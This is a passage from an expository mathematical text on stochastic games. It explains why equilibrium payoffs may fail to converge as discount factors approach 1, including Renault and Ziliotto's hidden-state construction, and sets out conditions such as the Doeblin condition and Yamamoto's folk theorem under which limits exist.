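The payoffs add up to 1/2 after T and to at most 1 after B, so x + y is at most 1/2 + b/2. Hence x is at most 1/2 + ε and y is at most b/2 + ε, so (x, y) is within ε of (1/2, b/2) in each coordinate. Therefore, for every δ ≥ 1 − 2ε, the Hausdorff distance between the set of ε-equilibrium payoffs and the whole segment is at most about 1.42ε.

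Allowing ε-equilibria also recovers the missing segment in the second game. If N is the largest number with 3δᴺ ≥ 1, waiting gives player 1 less than 1/δ, so choosing M instead lowers player 1's payoff by less than (1 − δ)/δ. Player 1 can therefore randomise between waiting and M in an ε-equilibrium once δ is close enough to 1.

N has to grow as the players become more patient, so these strategies depend on δ and do not give a uniform equilibrium. In the first game, any fixed N would leave player 1 with almost nothing in k₃ at high enough δ. If the players randomise independently, they also cannot leave k₃ through (B, R) with probability close to 1/2 without a substantial risk of a mismatch. Renault and Ziliotto find that (1/2, 0) is the only uniform equilibrium payoff.

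### What patient players would do

In a working-paper version, Renault and Ziliotto argue that (1/2, 0) is nevertheless the reasonable prediction for the first game. It is the only stationary equilibrium payoff at every δ and the only uniform equilibrium payoff, and every converging selection of equilibrium payoffs tends to it. They also point out that B is risky for player 1, who can get 1/2 for certain and has almost no chance of getting more.

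The discount factors that produce the segment are also so rare that one drawn at random from an interval would almost certainly not be among them. At every other δ above 0, E(δ) is {(1/2, 0)}. The argument for (1/2, 0) is weaker if the players ignore tiny gains or can watch a coin toss, because (1/2, 1/2) is then available at every high δ, and it is just as good for player 1 and better for player 2.

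The critical discount factors are equally rare in the second game, and E(δ) also converges if we exclude them. But the limit contains (1, 1), (1/3, 0) and every payoff from (1, 0) to (3, 0), so it gives no single prediction. If we consider only stationary equilibria, the limit contains only (1, 1), (3, 0) and (1/3, 0), which are also the uniform equilibrium payoffs that Renault and Ziliotto report.

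### Two open questions

In both games E(δ) has zero area at every δ, whereas many folk theorems assume that the limit set has positive area. Renault and Ziliotto ask whether E(δ) and E′(δ) must converge if the equilibrium payoff sets have a nonempty interior. This condition could help because the players could correct small timing errors by adjusting later payoffs. For example, suppose that in the first game at δ = 0.99 the players could sustain any payoff close to (0, 1) after (B, R). They could then switch after 69 stages and continue with a payoff of about (−0.0003, 1.0003), which would give both players exactly 1/2 from k₃ on.

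The set of equilibrium payoffs from the starting state can have an area and still have no limit. For example, we can add a new starting state that pays nothing for one stage and then leads, with equal probability, to k₁ or to the one-state prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium of the new game combines an equilibrium from k₁ with one of the dilemma. Since the dilemma's equilibrium payoffs have an area when δ is close to 1, so do those of the new game. But player 2's highest equilibrium payoff is close to 1 when δᴺ = 1/2 for some N, and close to 3/4 otherwise, so the sets have no limit as δ tends to 1. A useful condition would therefore also have to restrict the payoffs from later states such as k₁.

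Their other question is whether equilibrium payoffs must converge when the players have an extensive-form correlation device. Neither game shows that convergence can fail in this case, because a coin tossed during play restores (1/2, 1/2) in the first game and fills the missing segment in the second. No later work appears to have settled either question for games with observed states. For games in which the players cannot see the state, Renault and Ziliotto give an example where the equilibrium payoff sets fail to converge, even though the sets have full dimension and the players may use an extensive-form device.

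## A game with hidden states in which no limit payoff exists

In the two games with observed states, the equilibrium payoff sets have no limit, but some payoffs can still be achieved, at least approximately, in equilibrium at every high discount factor. Renault and Ziliotto constructed a game in which the players cannot see the state and no payoff has this property.

### Playing with a shared belief

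A hidden stochastic game has finitely many states, actions and public signals. The players still see each other's actions, but at the start of each stage they both see a signal instead of the state. After actions i and j in state k, the next state and signal are k′ and s with probability q(k′, s | k, i, j). If the signal always reveals the state, this is an ordinary stochastic game.

The game has known payoffs if the players can always tell from the signals what their actions would earn them now. More precisely, we can divide the states into groups so that all states in a group have the same payoff functions and every signal reveals the current group. The players may then be unsure only about which state their actions will lead to.

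Renault and Ziliotto describe two firms that extract a resource from a deposit of unknown size. In each period, the firms choose how much to extract, then sell it at the market price. They learn the exact stock only once it has fallen to some level M. Suppose M is 10 and the deposit holds either 15 or 25 units, with equal probability. If the firms extract 6 units in total, the stock falls to 9 or 19. They then learn either that 9 units are left or that the stock is still above 10, in which case it must be 19. If they extract only 4 units, the stock is 11 or 21 and they learn nothing. As long as the firms cannot extract more than 10 units in a period, they always know their current payoffs, but not how long the resource will last.

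Because the players see the same signals and actions, they always share the same belief, which is a probability p(k) for each state k. After actions i and j and signal s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p′(k′) = Σₖ p(k) q(k′, s | k, i, j) / Σₖ Σₗ p(k) q(l, s | k, i, j).

The numerator is the probability that the next state is k′ and the signal is s, and the denominator is the total probability of s. The formula uses the actions the players took, not the strategies they were supposed to follow, so a deviation cannot make their beliefs differ.

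We can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new game in which the players see everything. Each pair of actions gives the expected payoff under the current belief, and each signal updates the belief. The new game has the same equilibrium payoffs as the original. A stationary strategy depends only on the current belief, and a stationary equilibrium still exists at every δ. E′(δ) now denotes the payoffs of sequential equilibria, in which each player's strategy is optimal after every history, given the shared belief.

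The new game can have infinitely many states, because even two hidden states allow a different belief for every number between 0 and 1. Shapley's equation and the conditions for a stationary equilibrium still hold, but there is one set of them for each belief. The algebraic proof of convergence fails when there are infinitely many beliefs, because the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem applies only to finitely many conditions in finitely many unknowns. In the two-firm example, the belief depends only on how much the firms have extracted and whether the stock is still above 10. Only finitely many beliefs can arise, so stationary equilibrium payoffs still converge. In the next game, the players can reach infinitely many beliefs.

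### The theorem

For each ε between 0 and 5/12 and each r between 0 and ε/5, Renault and Ziliotto construct a hidden stochastic game with known payoffs, 13 states and four actions for each player. The game is symmetric between the players, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Both players know the starting state.

With ε = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the set of equilibrium payoffs is the square [0.25, 0.35]² for some δ arbitrarily close to 1 and the square [0.65, 0.75]² for others. This holds for E(δ), E′(δ) and the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs, which always converges when the players see the state. For every initial belief and every δ, the set of sequential equilibrium payoffs contains a square with sides of 0.1.

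Renault and Ziliotto build the game in five steps.

### Step 1: a risk that falls slowly and resets

Let q be a risk that starts at 1. In each period it falls to αq with probability α, and otherwise it returns to 1. The possible risks are 1, α, α² and so on, and the risk must fall a times in a row to reach α^a.

The expected wait for this is (α^(−a) − 1)/(1 − α) periods. With α = 0.1, the risk takes 10 periods on average to reach 0.1, 110 to reach 0.01, and 1,110 to reach 0.001. Each further reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before.

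### Step 2: one player who chooses when to jump

Now suppose a player watches the risk and decides when to jump. The player earns 0 before jumping and 1 forever after a successful jump. The jump fails with probability q, in which case the player earns 0 forever.

The best plan is to choose a whole number a and jump once the risk has fallen to α^a. Compared with earning 1 from the start, the player's loss is about

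α^a + ((1 − δ)/(1 − α)) α^(−a)

when δ is close to 1. The first term is the risk of a failed jump, and the second is the cost of waiting. If a could be any number, the player would make the two terms equal by choosing a so that α^a = √((1 − δ)/(1 − α)). The loss would then be twice this square root.

But a must be a whole number. With α = 0.1 again and δ = 0.99991, the ideal a is exactly 2. The player jumps at a risk of 0.01 and loses another 0.01 by waiting, for a total loss of 0.02. At δ = 0.999991, the ideal a is 2.5, which would give a total loss of about 0.0063. With a = 2, the risk is 0.01 and the loss from waiting is 0.001. With a = 3, the two values are swapped. Either way the total loss is 0.011, or about 1.74 times the loss at a = 2.5.

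When the ideal a falls halfway between two whole numbers, the loss is (1/√α + √α)/2 times what it would be at the ideal a, or about 50 times for α = 0.0001. So if α is small, some discount factors suit the player much better than others. The good ones, at which the ideal a is a whole number, recur each time 1 − δ is multiplied by α².

Renault and Ziliotto count a discount factor as bad if the ideal a is at least 1/4 away from every whole number. They write these discount factors as 1 − δ = (1 − α)α^(2a + η), where a is a whole number and η is between 1/2 and 3/2. (Their working paper prints −3/2 as the lower end of this interval, but that would include the good discount factors as well.)

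With one player, the value still converges to 1, because the loss tends to 0 at both good and bad discount factors. More generally, Renault notes that the values of a one-player problem have only one possible uniform limit, however many states there are.

### Step 3: two players with opposed interests

The next game has two sides, and the players' payoffs add up to 1 at every stage. On player 1's side, player 1 earns 0 and player 2 earns 1. Player 1 watches a risk with parameter α and decides when to jump. A successful jump moves play to player 2's side, where the risk starts at 1. After a failed jump, player 1 earns 0 forever. Player 2's side works the same way, with the payoffs reversed and a risk with parameter β. Play starts on player 2's side.

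Each player wants to leave their own side as soon as they safely can. The reward for a successful jump now depends on what happens on the other side, but its size does not affect the best time to jump. Each player therefore has a best plan that does not depend on the opponent's, which is rare in a zero-sum game. Let L1 and L2 be the players' losses from step 2.

Write v for player 1's value at the start of player 2's side, and w for player 1's value at the start of player 1's side. Then

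w = (1 − L1)v and 1 − v = (1 − L2)(1 − w),

which gives v = L2/(L1 + L2 − L1L2). When the losses are small, this is about

L2/(L1 + L2).

On each visit to player 1's side, player 2 gains a fraction L1 of the total payoff still to come, because player 1 waits or a jump fails. On each visit to player 2's side, player 1 gains a fraction L2. As the players become more patient, both fractions shrink, but play crosses between the two sides more often. The value therefore depends on the ratio of L1 to L2, not on their size. If L1 is 0.02 and L2 is 0.01, player 1 gets about 1/3, and the result is the same if both are a thousand times smaller. The ratio need not converge as the players become more patient, so the value need not converge either.

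If α and β are equal, the losses are equal too and the value tends to 1/2. To prevent the value from converging, we need some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1 that favor player 1 and others, also arbitrarily close to 1, that favor player 2. Renault and Ziliotto obtain both kinds by taking α = 1/n and β = 1/(n + 1).

Take n = 10. Each time player 1's ideal a rises by 1, player 2's ideal b rises by ln 10/ln 11, or about 0.96. The two start almost in step, but b falls behind by another 0.04 each time:

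| Ideal a | Ideal b | Who has a whole number? | Value for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | both, nearly | about 1/2 |
| 12.5 | 12 | player 2 | about 0.37 |
| 13 | 12.5 | player 1 | about 0.64 |
| 25 | 24 | both | about 1/2 |

After about 25 rounds, b is a whole unit behind and the pattern starts again. Because b slips by only 0.04 at a time, it cannot skip the middle of the range between two whole numbers, so the pattern repeats forever. For larger n, b slips even less each time, and the value swings further because a player with a badly placed ideal number loses about √n/2 times as much as the opponent. For any ε > 0, if n is large enough, the value comes within ε of 0 and within ε of 1 infinitely often.

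This choice makes the proof short, but the value swings only when the players are extraordinarily patient. With n = 10,000, the two ideal numbers first differ by half a unit when 1 − δ has more than 360,000 zeros after the decimal point. Other parameters, such as α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻⁴, give large swings at much lower levels of patience.

- At 1 − δ = 10⁻⁸, player 2's ideal b is 1, but player 1's ideal a is 2/3. The losses are about 0.0002 for player 2 and 0.01 for player 1, so the value is about 0.02.
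- At 1 − δ = 10⁻¹², player 1's ideal a is 1, but player 2's ideal b is 1.5. Player 1 now loses about 0.000002 and player 2 about 0.0001, so the value is about 0.98.

The same two situations recur each time 1 − δ shrinks by a further factor of 10²⁴.

### Step 4: replacing the risk with two hidden states

The game in step 3 has infinitely many states, one for each possible risk on each side. In step 4, each side has only two states, a dangerous one where a jump fails and a safe one where it succeeds, and the players cannot tell them apart. The risk q is now the probability the players assign to the state being dangerous.

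If player 1 waits, the players see a good or a bad signal, with these probabilities:

| Current state | Good signal, next state safe | Good signal, next state dangerous | Bad signal, next state dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | α(1 − α) | α² | 1 − α |
| Safe | α | 0 | 1 − α |

A good signal has probability α in both states. If the players believe the state is dangerous with probability q, the probability of a good signal followed by the dangerous state is qα². By Bayes' rule, their belief after a good signal is qα²/α = αq. After a bad signal, they know the state is dangerous, so q returns to 1. The belief therefore behaves exactly like the risk in step 1. Player 2's side works the same way, with β in place of α.

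The game has six states, counting those on the two sides and the two absorbing states that play enters after a failed jump. The signals always show which side play is on, so the game has known payoffs. Its value is the same as in step 3.

The players have just two actions, but their beliefs can only be 1, α, α² and so on. This limits the risks they can take, just as the gaps in player 1's action set did in the earlier game with infinitely many actions.

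### Step 5: one choice at the start, and a side game

The game in step 4 is still zero-sum, so it has a single equilibrium payoff at each δ. The last step turns the swings of its value into swings between two outcomes that are equally good for both players.

First, rescale the payoffs of 0 and 1 to 0.05 and 0.95. The value v of the rescaled game is then about 0.07 when the original value is 0.02, and about 0.93 when it is 0.98. Next, add an opening stage in which each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each earns 0.3 forever. If both choose B, each earns 0.7 forever. If only one of them chooses B, they play the hidden game from the second stage on, with that player in the role of player 1. For patient players, the opening choice is then worth approximately:

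| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0.3, 0.3 | 1 − v, v |
| Player 1: B | v, 1 − v | 0.7, 0.7 |

When v is 0.07, A is better whatever the other player does, since 0.3 is more than 0.07 and 0.93 is more than 0.7. The opening stage is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both players get 0.3, although (B, B) would give them 0.7 each. They cannot use threats to sustain (B, B), because a player who deviates to A enters a game in which the opponent cannot push their payoff below 1 − v. When v is 0.93, B is better whatever the other player does, and both players get 0.7.

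The game so far has only one equilibrium payoff at each of these discount factors. To give the set of equilibrium payoffs an interior, Renault and Ziliotto add a side game, which the players play at every stage alongside the main one. In it, each player decides whether the *other* gains or loses 0.05. Since players cannot affect their own payoffs in the side game, they are willing to randomise with any probabilities. Each player's average payoff from the side game can therefore be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, which turns the point (0.3, 0.3) into the square [0.25, 0.35]² and (0.7, 0.7) into [0.65, 0.75]².

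The players could also use the side game to reward or punish each other for their opening choices, but not by enough to change those choices. Suppose v is 0.07 and only player 1 has chosen B. Player 2 can secure at least 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88 from then on. The two payoffs add up to at most 1.1, so player 1 gets at most 0.22 in any equilibrium. If both had chosen A, player 1 would have got at least 0.25. If player 2 chooses B, player 1 gets at least 0.88 from A and at most 0.75 from B. Player 1 therefore always prefers A, and so does player 2. Similar calculations show that both always prefer B when v is 0.93.

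Each player has four actions, two in the main game and two in the side game. The 13 states are the starting state, two states in which both players earn 0.3 or 0.7, four for the two sides of the hidden game, four for the same game with the roles exchanged, and two absorbing states that follow a failed jump.

### Why the usual remedies fail

The games with observed states depended on exact timing or exact indifference. In this game, the players prefer one opening action by a clear margin at the discount factors in question.

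This is why small changes in the payoffs do not produce a limit. If every payoff changes by at most η, the value that a player can secure in the hidden game also changes by at most η. Renault and Ziliotto prove that, for ε = 0.3 and r = 0.05, the equilibrium payoffs stay within η of the two squares for every η below 0.00125. The change may end the players' indifference in the side game. But once both have chosen A, or both B, they repeat a one-state game, and by the ordinary folk theorem patient players can still reach almost the whole square.

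Excluding a few discount factors helped in the games with observed states, but it does not help here. The hidden game's value changes continuously with δ, so the discount factors that lead to 0.3 form intervals arbitrarily close to 1, and so do those that lead to 0.7.

A correlation device does not restore convergence here either. Its messages can change what a player expects the opponent to do in the opening stage, but at these discount factors the same action is better whatever the opponent does. Messages also cannot reduce what a player can secure after that stage. Renault and Ziliotto show that the equilibrium payoffs are the same two squares even if the players can both send private messages to the mediator and receive them.

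The gap remains even if the players accept any strategies from which neither could gain more than 0.001 by deviating. When v is 0.07, choosing B in the opening stage lowers a player's payoff by at least 0.03, so each player can choose B with a probability of at most about 7%. When v is 0.93, each can choose A with a probability of at most 0.5%. No pair of strategies satisfies both conditions, so the game has no uniform equilibrium payoff. By Vieille's theorem, every two-player game with observed states has one.

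Renault and Ziliotto defended a single prediction for the seven-state game, but they see no reasonable prediction for the hidden game. Even if we know that the players are extremely patient, we can't tell whether they will earn about 0.3 or about 0.7.

### The zero-sum game behind the construction

The construction extends a zero-sum example that Ziliotto (2013) used to refute two conjectures Jean-François Mertens made in 1986. Ziliotto's paper, *Zero-sum repeated games*, appeared in a journal in 2016. The conjectures concern a very general class of two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states, actions and signals, in which the players may receive private signals.

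- The value of the discounted game as δ approaches 1, and the average value of the n-stage game as n grows, converge to the same limit.
- If player 1 sees everything that player 2 sees, this limit is also the most that player 1 can guarantee in all sufficiently long games.

Game theorists had proved both conjectures for many special classes of games, but Ziliotto's example disproves them. The players in it see the same signals, so player 1 sees everything that player 2 sees, yet the discounted value has no limit.

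The example has seven states, and each player has two actions. As in step 3, play moves between two sides, and on each side one player decides when to jump. Both players' risks return to 1 with probability 1/2 in each period. Player 1's risk halves after every good signal, so it can be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Player 2's side has an extra hidden state, so the risk does not change after one good signal but falls to a quarter of its previous value after two in a row. Player 2 can therefore jump only at risks such as 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64.

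With λ = 1 − δ, the ideal risk for both players is about √(2λ). If this risk is 1/16, for example, both players can choose it, so their losses are equal and the value is close to 1/2. If it is 1/32, player 1 can choose it, but player 2 has to take half or twice the ideal risk. Player 1's loss is then 2√(2λ) and player 2's is 2.5√(2λ), so the value is close to 2.5/4.5, or 5/9. Both cases recur for λ arbitrarily close to 0, so the value keeps moving between 1/2 and 5/9.

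The range from 1/2 to 5/9 is too narrow for the two outcomes in Renault and Ziliotto's theorem. In the opening stage, the players compare v with ε, so the value must pass above and below ε. If the value stayed in this range, ε would have to lie there too, and the common payoffs ε and 1 − ε would differ by less than 1/9. Renault and Ziliotto make the value vary almost from 0 to 1 by choosing a different α and β for the two players.

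Ziliotto also widened the range, for a different purpose. In a variant of the example, player 1's risk falls only after every c good signals in a row, by a factor of 2^c, and player 2's only after every 2c, by a factor of 4^c. The value then moves between 1/2 and

(2^c + 2^(−c)) / (2^c + 2^(−c) + 2),

which is 5/9 for c = 1 and about 0.94 for c = 5. The swings are also slower, and the average value of the n-stage game follows that of the discounted game with λ = 1/n closely enough that, for large c, it does not converge either.

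The value can fail to converge even if the players receive no signals about the state. In another of Ziliotto's examples, they see only each other's actions, and their own random choices of action replace the random signals. While a player waits, the way the state changes depends on whether the two players' actions match. If either player chooses between two actions with equal probability, a match has probability 1/2 whatever the other does. Both players see whether their actions matched and update their belief as they would after a good or a bad signal. In a further example, the value fails to converge when only one player sees the state.

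A uniform value would have to be the limit of the discounted values, which does not exist here. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) notes that these games therefore have no uniform value, unlike games with observed states. The repeated movement between the two sides also matters. *Acyclic Gambling Games* (2017) contrasts the examples of Vigeral and Ziliotto with several classes of "irreversible" zero-sum games, whose values converge even with infinitely many states.

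### Shorter stages

The swings also depend on how much the players can learn in a single stage. Novikov (2024), in *Asymptotic Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, studied a version of the game in step 4 with α = 1/2 and β = 1/3. With stages of length 1, its value has no limit as the players become more patient. Novikov then shortened the stages to length h and reduced the payoffs and the probabilities of changing state in proportion to h. If h goes to 0 first and the players then become more patient, the value converges.

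When stages are short, each signal changes the belief only slightly, instead of sending it back to 1 or cutting it in half. If player 1 waits at belief q, the belief falls by hq/2 or rises by h(1 − q), each with probability 1/2. Over many short stages these changes average out, and the belief drifts towards 2/3, where the expected rise and fall are equal. On player 2's side it drifts towards 3/4. A player can no longer reach a very low risk by waiting for a run of good signals, so the widely spaced risks that caused the swings disappear. Novikov points out that shortening the stages cannot restore a limit in this way if the players see the state.

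## Conditions under which games with hidden states do have a limit

The algebraic proof of convergence fails when the players can hold infinitely many beliefs about a hidden state, so convergence must be proved another way. With a single decision-maker, the limit always exists. With two players, the known results assume restrictions on how actions and signals change the belief. Some restrictions guarantee a limit that may depend on the initial belief, and stronger ones guarantee the same limit from every initial belief.

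### One decision-maker

*Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2002) proves that if there is only one player and there are finitely many states, actions and signals, the player's best payoff converges from every initial belief as δ approaches 1. For every ε > 0, there is also a single strategy that comes within ε of the best payoff for all δ close enough to 1.

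One of their examples amounts to repairing a machine that starts out broken. Each repair earns nothing and succeeds with probability 1/2. Running the machine earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, but the player never learns which. After ten repairs the machine is still broken with probability 1/1,024, so a player who then runs it forever has an expected long-run payoff of about 0.999 per period. The value tends to 1 as δ approaches 1, but no single strategy is optimal for every δ near 1, because a more patient player should make more repairs first.

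The general proof joins good plans together. Let w be the highest level to which the value of the n-stage problem keeps returning as n grows, and take optimal plans for longer and longer horizons at which the value is within ε of w. Each plan has a date from which its average payoff stays above w − 2ε until the horizon. Suppose there are no signals, so each plan leads to a definite belief at its date. Since the beliefs lie in a bounded region of finite dimension, infinitely many of the plans have nearly the same belief at their dates. The player can therefore follow the first plan up to its date and then switch to the later part of a much longer plan. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a difference in belief changes the payoff of any strategy by no more than that difference. The combined plan thus earns at least w − 4ε over all horizons from some fixed length up to a length we can make as large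 as we like, so the value cannot keep falling well below w. With signals, the belief at each date is random, and Rosenberg and colleagues instead match the probabilities of finitely many groups of similar beliefs.

The switch relies on one player controlling the belief. With two opposed players, the belief also depends on player 2's actions. Player 1's optimal plan can reach its profitable stretch at different dates and with different beliefs depending on how player 2 replies, so there may be no belief at which player 1 can safely switch.

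Even with one player, the limit can depend on the initial belief. In an example from Yamamoto, the state alternates between A and B. The player guesses it in every period, earning 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, but never learns the result. A player who knows the first state earns 1 in every period. On average, one who is 80% sure of the first state earns 0.6 and one who starts at 50–50 earns 0, however patient they are.

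### When the order of actions does not matter

*Commutative Stochastic Games* (Venel, 2016) studies games in which the players see each other's actions but receive no signals about the state. Transitions are commutative if playing (i, j) and then (i′, j′) leads to the same probabilities of each state as playing the two pairs in the opposite order. For example, the state could be a hidden position on a circle. Each action pair moves it by its own number of steps, and the steps add up to the same total in any order.

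The belief then depends only on how often the players have used each action pair. If each player has two actions, the 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of play over 100 stages lead to at most 176,851 different beliefs. Applying the same action pair to two beliefs never moves them further apart. Venel uses these properties to prove that every finite zero-sum game of this kind has a uniform value, and therefore that its discounted value converges. With general payoffs, two-player games of this kind have a uniform equilibrium.

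The value can depend on the initial belief even when the transitions are commutative. If the state never changes, the transitions are commutative, but the players never learn anything. If one state always gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and the other always gives 0, the value is the initial probability of the first state. Venel notes that Kohlberg and Zamir, and also Forges, had already proved that a uniform value exists when the state is fixed and the players receive public signals about it.

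As Renault and Ziliotto point out, Ziliotto's work shows that Venel's result needs commutativity. In the game without a limit, the order of actions matters, because a player who starts in the dangerous state may succeed by waiting before jumping but is stuck forever after jumping first.

*On values of repeated games with signals* (2014) proves that a uniform value also exists in recursive games with non-negative payoffs. In a recursive game, player 1 earns nothing until play reaches an absorbing state. The game without a limit is not recursive, because player 1 earns 1 per stage while play is on player 2's side.

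### How quickly two beliefs can merge

Suppose two firms face demand that is either high or low. Whatever they do, demand stays the same in the next period with probability 0.8. At the end of each period, both firms see whether sales were good or poor. Sales are good with probability 0.7 when demand is high and 0.3 when it is low.

Let g be the probability that the firms assign to high demand. Using Bayes' rule, they raise it to 0.7g/(0.7g + 0.3(1 − g)) after good sales and lower it to 0.3g/(0.3g + 0.7(1 − g)) after poor sales. If the updated probability is h, the probability of high demand in the next period is 0.2 + 0.6h. We can follow the same signals from two starting points, where the firms are certain that demand is high and where they are certain that it is low.

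| Sales | Belief if first certain of high demand | Belief if first certain of low demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Poor | 0.579 | 0.258 | 0.321 |
| Good | 0.657 | 0.469 | 0.189 |
| Good | 0.690 | 0.604 | 0.087 |
| Poor | 0.493 | 0.437 | 0.056 |

The beliefs merge because demand can change. Good sales multiply the odds of high demand by 7/3 and poor sales by 3/7, whatever the firms believed before, so a signal leaves the ratio between the odds in the two columns unchanged. The possible change in demand then reduces the logarithm of this ratio to at most 0.6 times its previous value. After the first period, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so their ratio is 16. Whatever the signals were, the two beliefs differ by at most 0.007 after ten periods and by less than 0.00005 after 20.

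The factor 0.6 is the Birkhoff coefficient, which *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* uses for games with any finite number of states. With two states, it is calculated from the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each next state while producing a given signal. For good sales, the rows are (0.56, 0.14) and (0.06, 0.24). Dividing the smaller diagonal product by the larger gives r = (0.14 · 0.06)/(0.56 · 0.24) = 1/16, and the coefficient is (1 − √r)/(1 + √r) = 0.6. The coefficient for poor sales is the same.

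### The Doeblin condition

The same paper uses a condition weaker than merging after every sequence of signals. It extends a condition that Doeblin formulated for Markov chains. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. A hidden stochastic game satisfies the Doeblin condition if, for every ε > 0, there are a stage m and a probability p > 0 with the following property. For every pair of strategies, there is a belief b* such that, from every initial belief, the belief at stage m is within ε of b* with probability at least p.

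The belief b* may depend on the strategies but not on the initial belief. Suppose we run the game twice, independently, with the same strategies but different initial beliefs. With probability at least p², both beliefs are within ε of b* at stage m, and therefore within 2ε of each other. If they are not, we can try again from the beliefs reached. The probability that all n attempts fail is at most (1 − p²)ⁿ. With p = 1/2, it is below 1% after 17 attempts.

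This condition is weaker than requiring every sequence of signals to merge the beliefs, as a small example shows. In a game with two states and no choices to make, the state becomes state 1 with probability 1/2 at each stage, and a signal reveals this. Otherwise, the state stays the same and the players see a second signal. From any belief, the players become certain of state 1 with probability 1/2 at the next stage, so the condition holds with m = 2 and p = 1/2. But if the players see only the second signal, a belief that starts certain of state 1 never merges with one that starts certain of state 2.

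Under the Doeblin condition, every zero-sum game with finitely many states, actions and signals has a uniform value, which is the same from every initial belief. The proof compares the hidden game with a finite one, in which the belief is updated exactly for a long block of stages and then rounded to the nearest point on a fixed grid. A state of the finite game consists of the last grid belief and the actions and signals since then. There are finitely many such states, so Mertens and Neyman's theorem applies to the finite game.

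To show that rounding errors do not build up over many blocks, the proof runs the two games side by side, with strategies in each that copy those in the other. Early in each block, the beliefs in the two games probably come within 2ε of each other. For the rest of the block, using the same strategies keeps the average payoffs within 2ε. The average payoffs of the two games therefore stay close over every horizon, and so do their uniform values.

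This also gives an algorithm that approximates the uniform value to any desired accuracy, provided we can calculate m and p for each ε. The algorithm is not practical, however. In the two-state example with ε = 0.01, the paper's formula gives blocks of 340,000 stages, and the finite game has to record every signal within a block. Without a condition of this kind, no algorithm can approximate the value in general, even in games with one player who receives no signals. Nor can any algorithm decide, for every game that satisfies the Doeblin condition, whether the value exceeds a given number.

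Two conditions on the transitions imply the Doeblin condition:

- In a game without signals, it is enough that every sufficiently long sequence of action pairs brings all initial beliefs close together. This holds, for instance, if for every action pair there is some state that play can reach in one step from every state.
- In a game with signals, it is enough that there is a length m such that every sequence of m action pairs and signals can lead from any state to any other. The game with two firms satisfies this with m = 1.

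### Why merging after shared histories is not enough

A natural way to relax these conditions is to compare only histories that are possible from both initial beliefs. The paper on the Doeblin condition calls a game weakly ergodic if, for every ε, all such histories of some fixed length bring the two beliefs within ε of each other. It shows that Ziliotto's seven-state game has this property, although it has no uniform value.

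On player 1's side of that game, different initial beliefs do merge after the same history. Each good signal halves the risk, so if one initial belief puts the risk at 1 and another at 0, ten good signals reduce the difference to 1/1,024. A bad signal sets both risks to 1. After a jump, the players know whether it succeeded, so the same outcome leads to the same belief from both starting points.

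But a failed jump ends in one of two absorbing states. If the players start certain that play is in one of them, they remain certain of it. No belief is close to both certainties, so the Doeblin condition fails. This does not violate weak ergodicity, because the signals in this version always show which absorbing state play is in, so no history can occur from both. In the game with the two firms, demand can always recover or fall again, and every sequence of signals is possible from every initial belief.

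### A folk theorem for hidden states

For general payoffs, Yamamoto's folk theorem covers hidden stochastic games in which a player's own payoffs reveal nothing beyond the public signals. Its premises are Dutta's, with initial beliefs in place of starting states. As δ approaches 1, the set of feasible payoffs and each player's minmax payoff must converge to limits that do not depend on the initial belief. The set V* of limit feasible payoffs that give each player at least their limit minmax payoff must have full dimension. The players also need a public lottery in every period.

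For every payoff in the interior of V*, there is then a threshold for δ above which that payoff is a sequential equilibrium payoff from every initial belief. E(δ) and E′(δ) therefore both converge to V*.

The equilibrium strategies resemble Dutta's, but a punishment of fixed length may be too mild here. When there are infinitely many beliefs, the punished player's average payoff over T periods can stay well above the long-run minmax payoff, even for large T. Yamamoto instead uses the public lottery to end the punishment at a random time. If the punishment continues with probability π after each period, the players face the same problem during it as in an infinite game with discount factor πδ, so the punisher can use the minmax strategy for that game. With π = 0.99, a punishment lasts 100 periods on average, and πδ approaches 0.99 as δ approaches 1. We first choose π close enough to 1 to make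 the punishment harsh, then let δ approach 1 so that the punisher still cares about payoffs after the punishment.

Both payoff premises hold if every signal and every next state are possible after every state and action pair. The two firms' market has this property. Suppose the firms play the earlier dilemma with good and bad times, where times are good when demand is high and bad when it is low. Every payoff is 1 higher in good times, and demand is high half the time in the long run, so the long-run payoffs are those of the one-state prisoner's dilemma plus 1/2. Given a public lottery, the equilibrium payoff sets converge from every initial belief to the quadrilateral with corners (1/2, 1/2), (2, 1/2), (3/2, 3/2) and (1/2, 2).

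### Connected beliefs

Many games do not allow every state to follow every other, so Yamamoto also gives weaker conditions. These concern the support of the players' belief, which is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. A game with finitely many states has only finitely many supports. Requiring that the players can reach every belief from every other would be too strong, because they can reach only finitely many beliefs in any given time.

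A set of states is globally accessible if, from every belief, the players can choose actions that lead, with probability above some fixed positive number, to a belief whose support lies inside that set. A set is uniformly transient if it is not globally accessible but, whenever it is the support of the belief, play may later reach a belief with a globally accessible support, whatever the players do. A game is uniformly connected if every single-state set is either globally accessible or uniformly transient.

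To see why this makes the feasible set independent of the initial belief, suppose the players want to maximise some weighted sum of their payoffs. Knowing more about the state can only help, so the highest sum they can achieve, M, occurs when they start out certain of some state k. If certainty of k is accessible, they can first reach it from any other belief, and the delay barely affects their payoffs when they are patient. If certainty of k is transient, their belief will eventually spread to some accessible support, and they can still get almost M from at least one belief with that support.

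They can then get almost M from every other belief with the same support. Suppose the first belief gives each state in the support a probability of at least 0.1. It is then a weighted average of any second belief with the same support and some third belief, with a weight of at least 0.1 on the second. Since information helps, the sum achievable from the first belief is at most the same weighted average of the sums achievable from the other two. Therefore, if the players fall short of M by 0.001 from the first belief, they fall short by at most 0.01 from the second.

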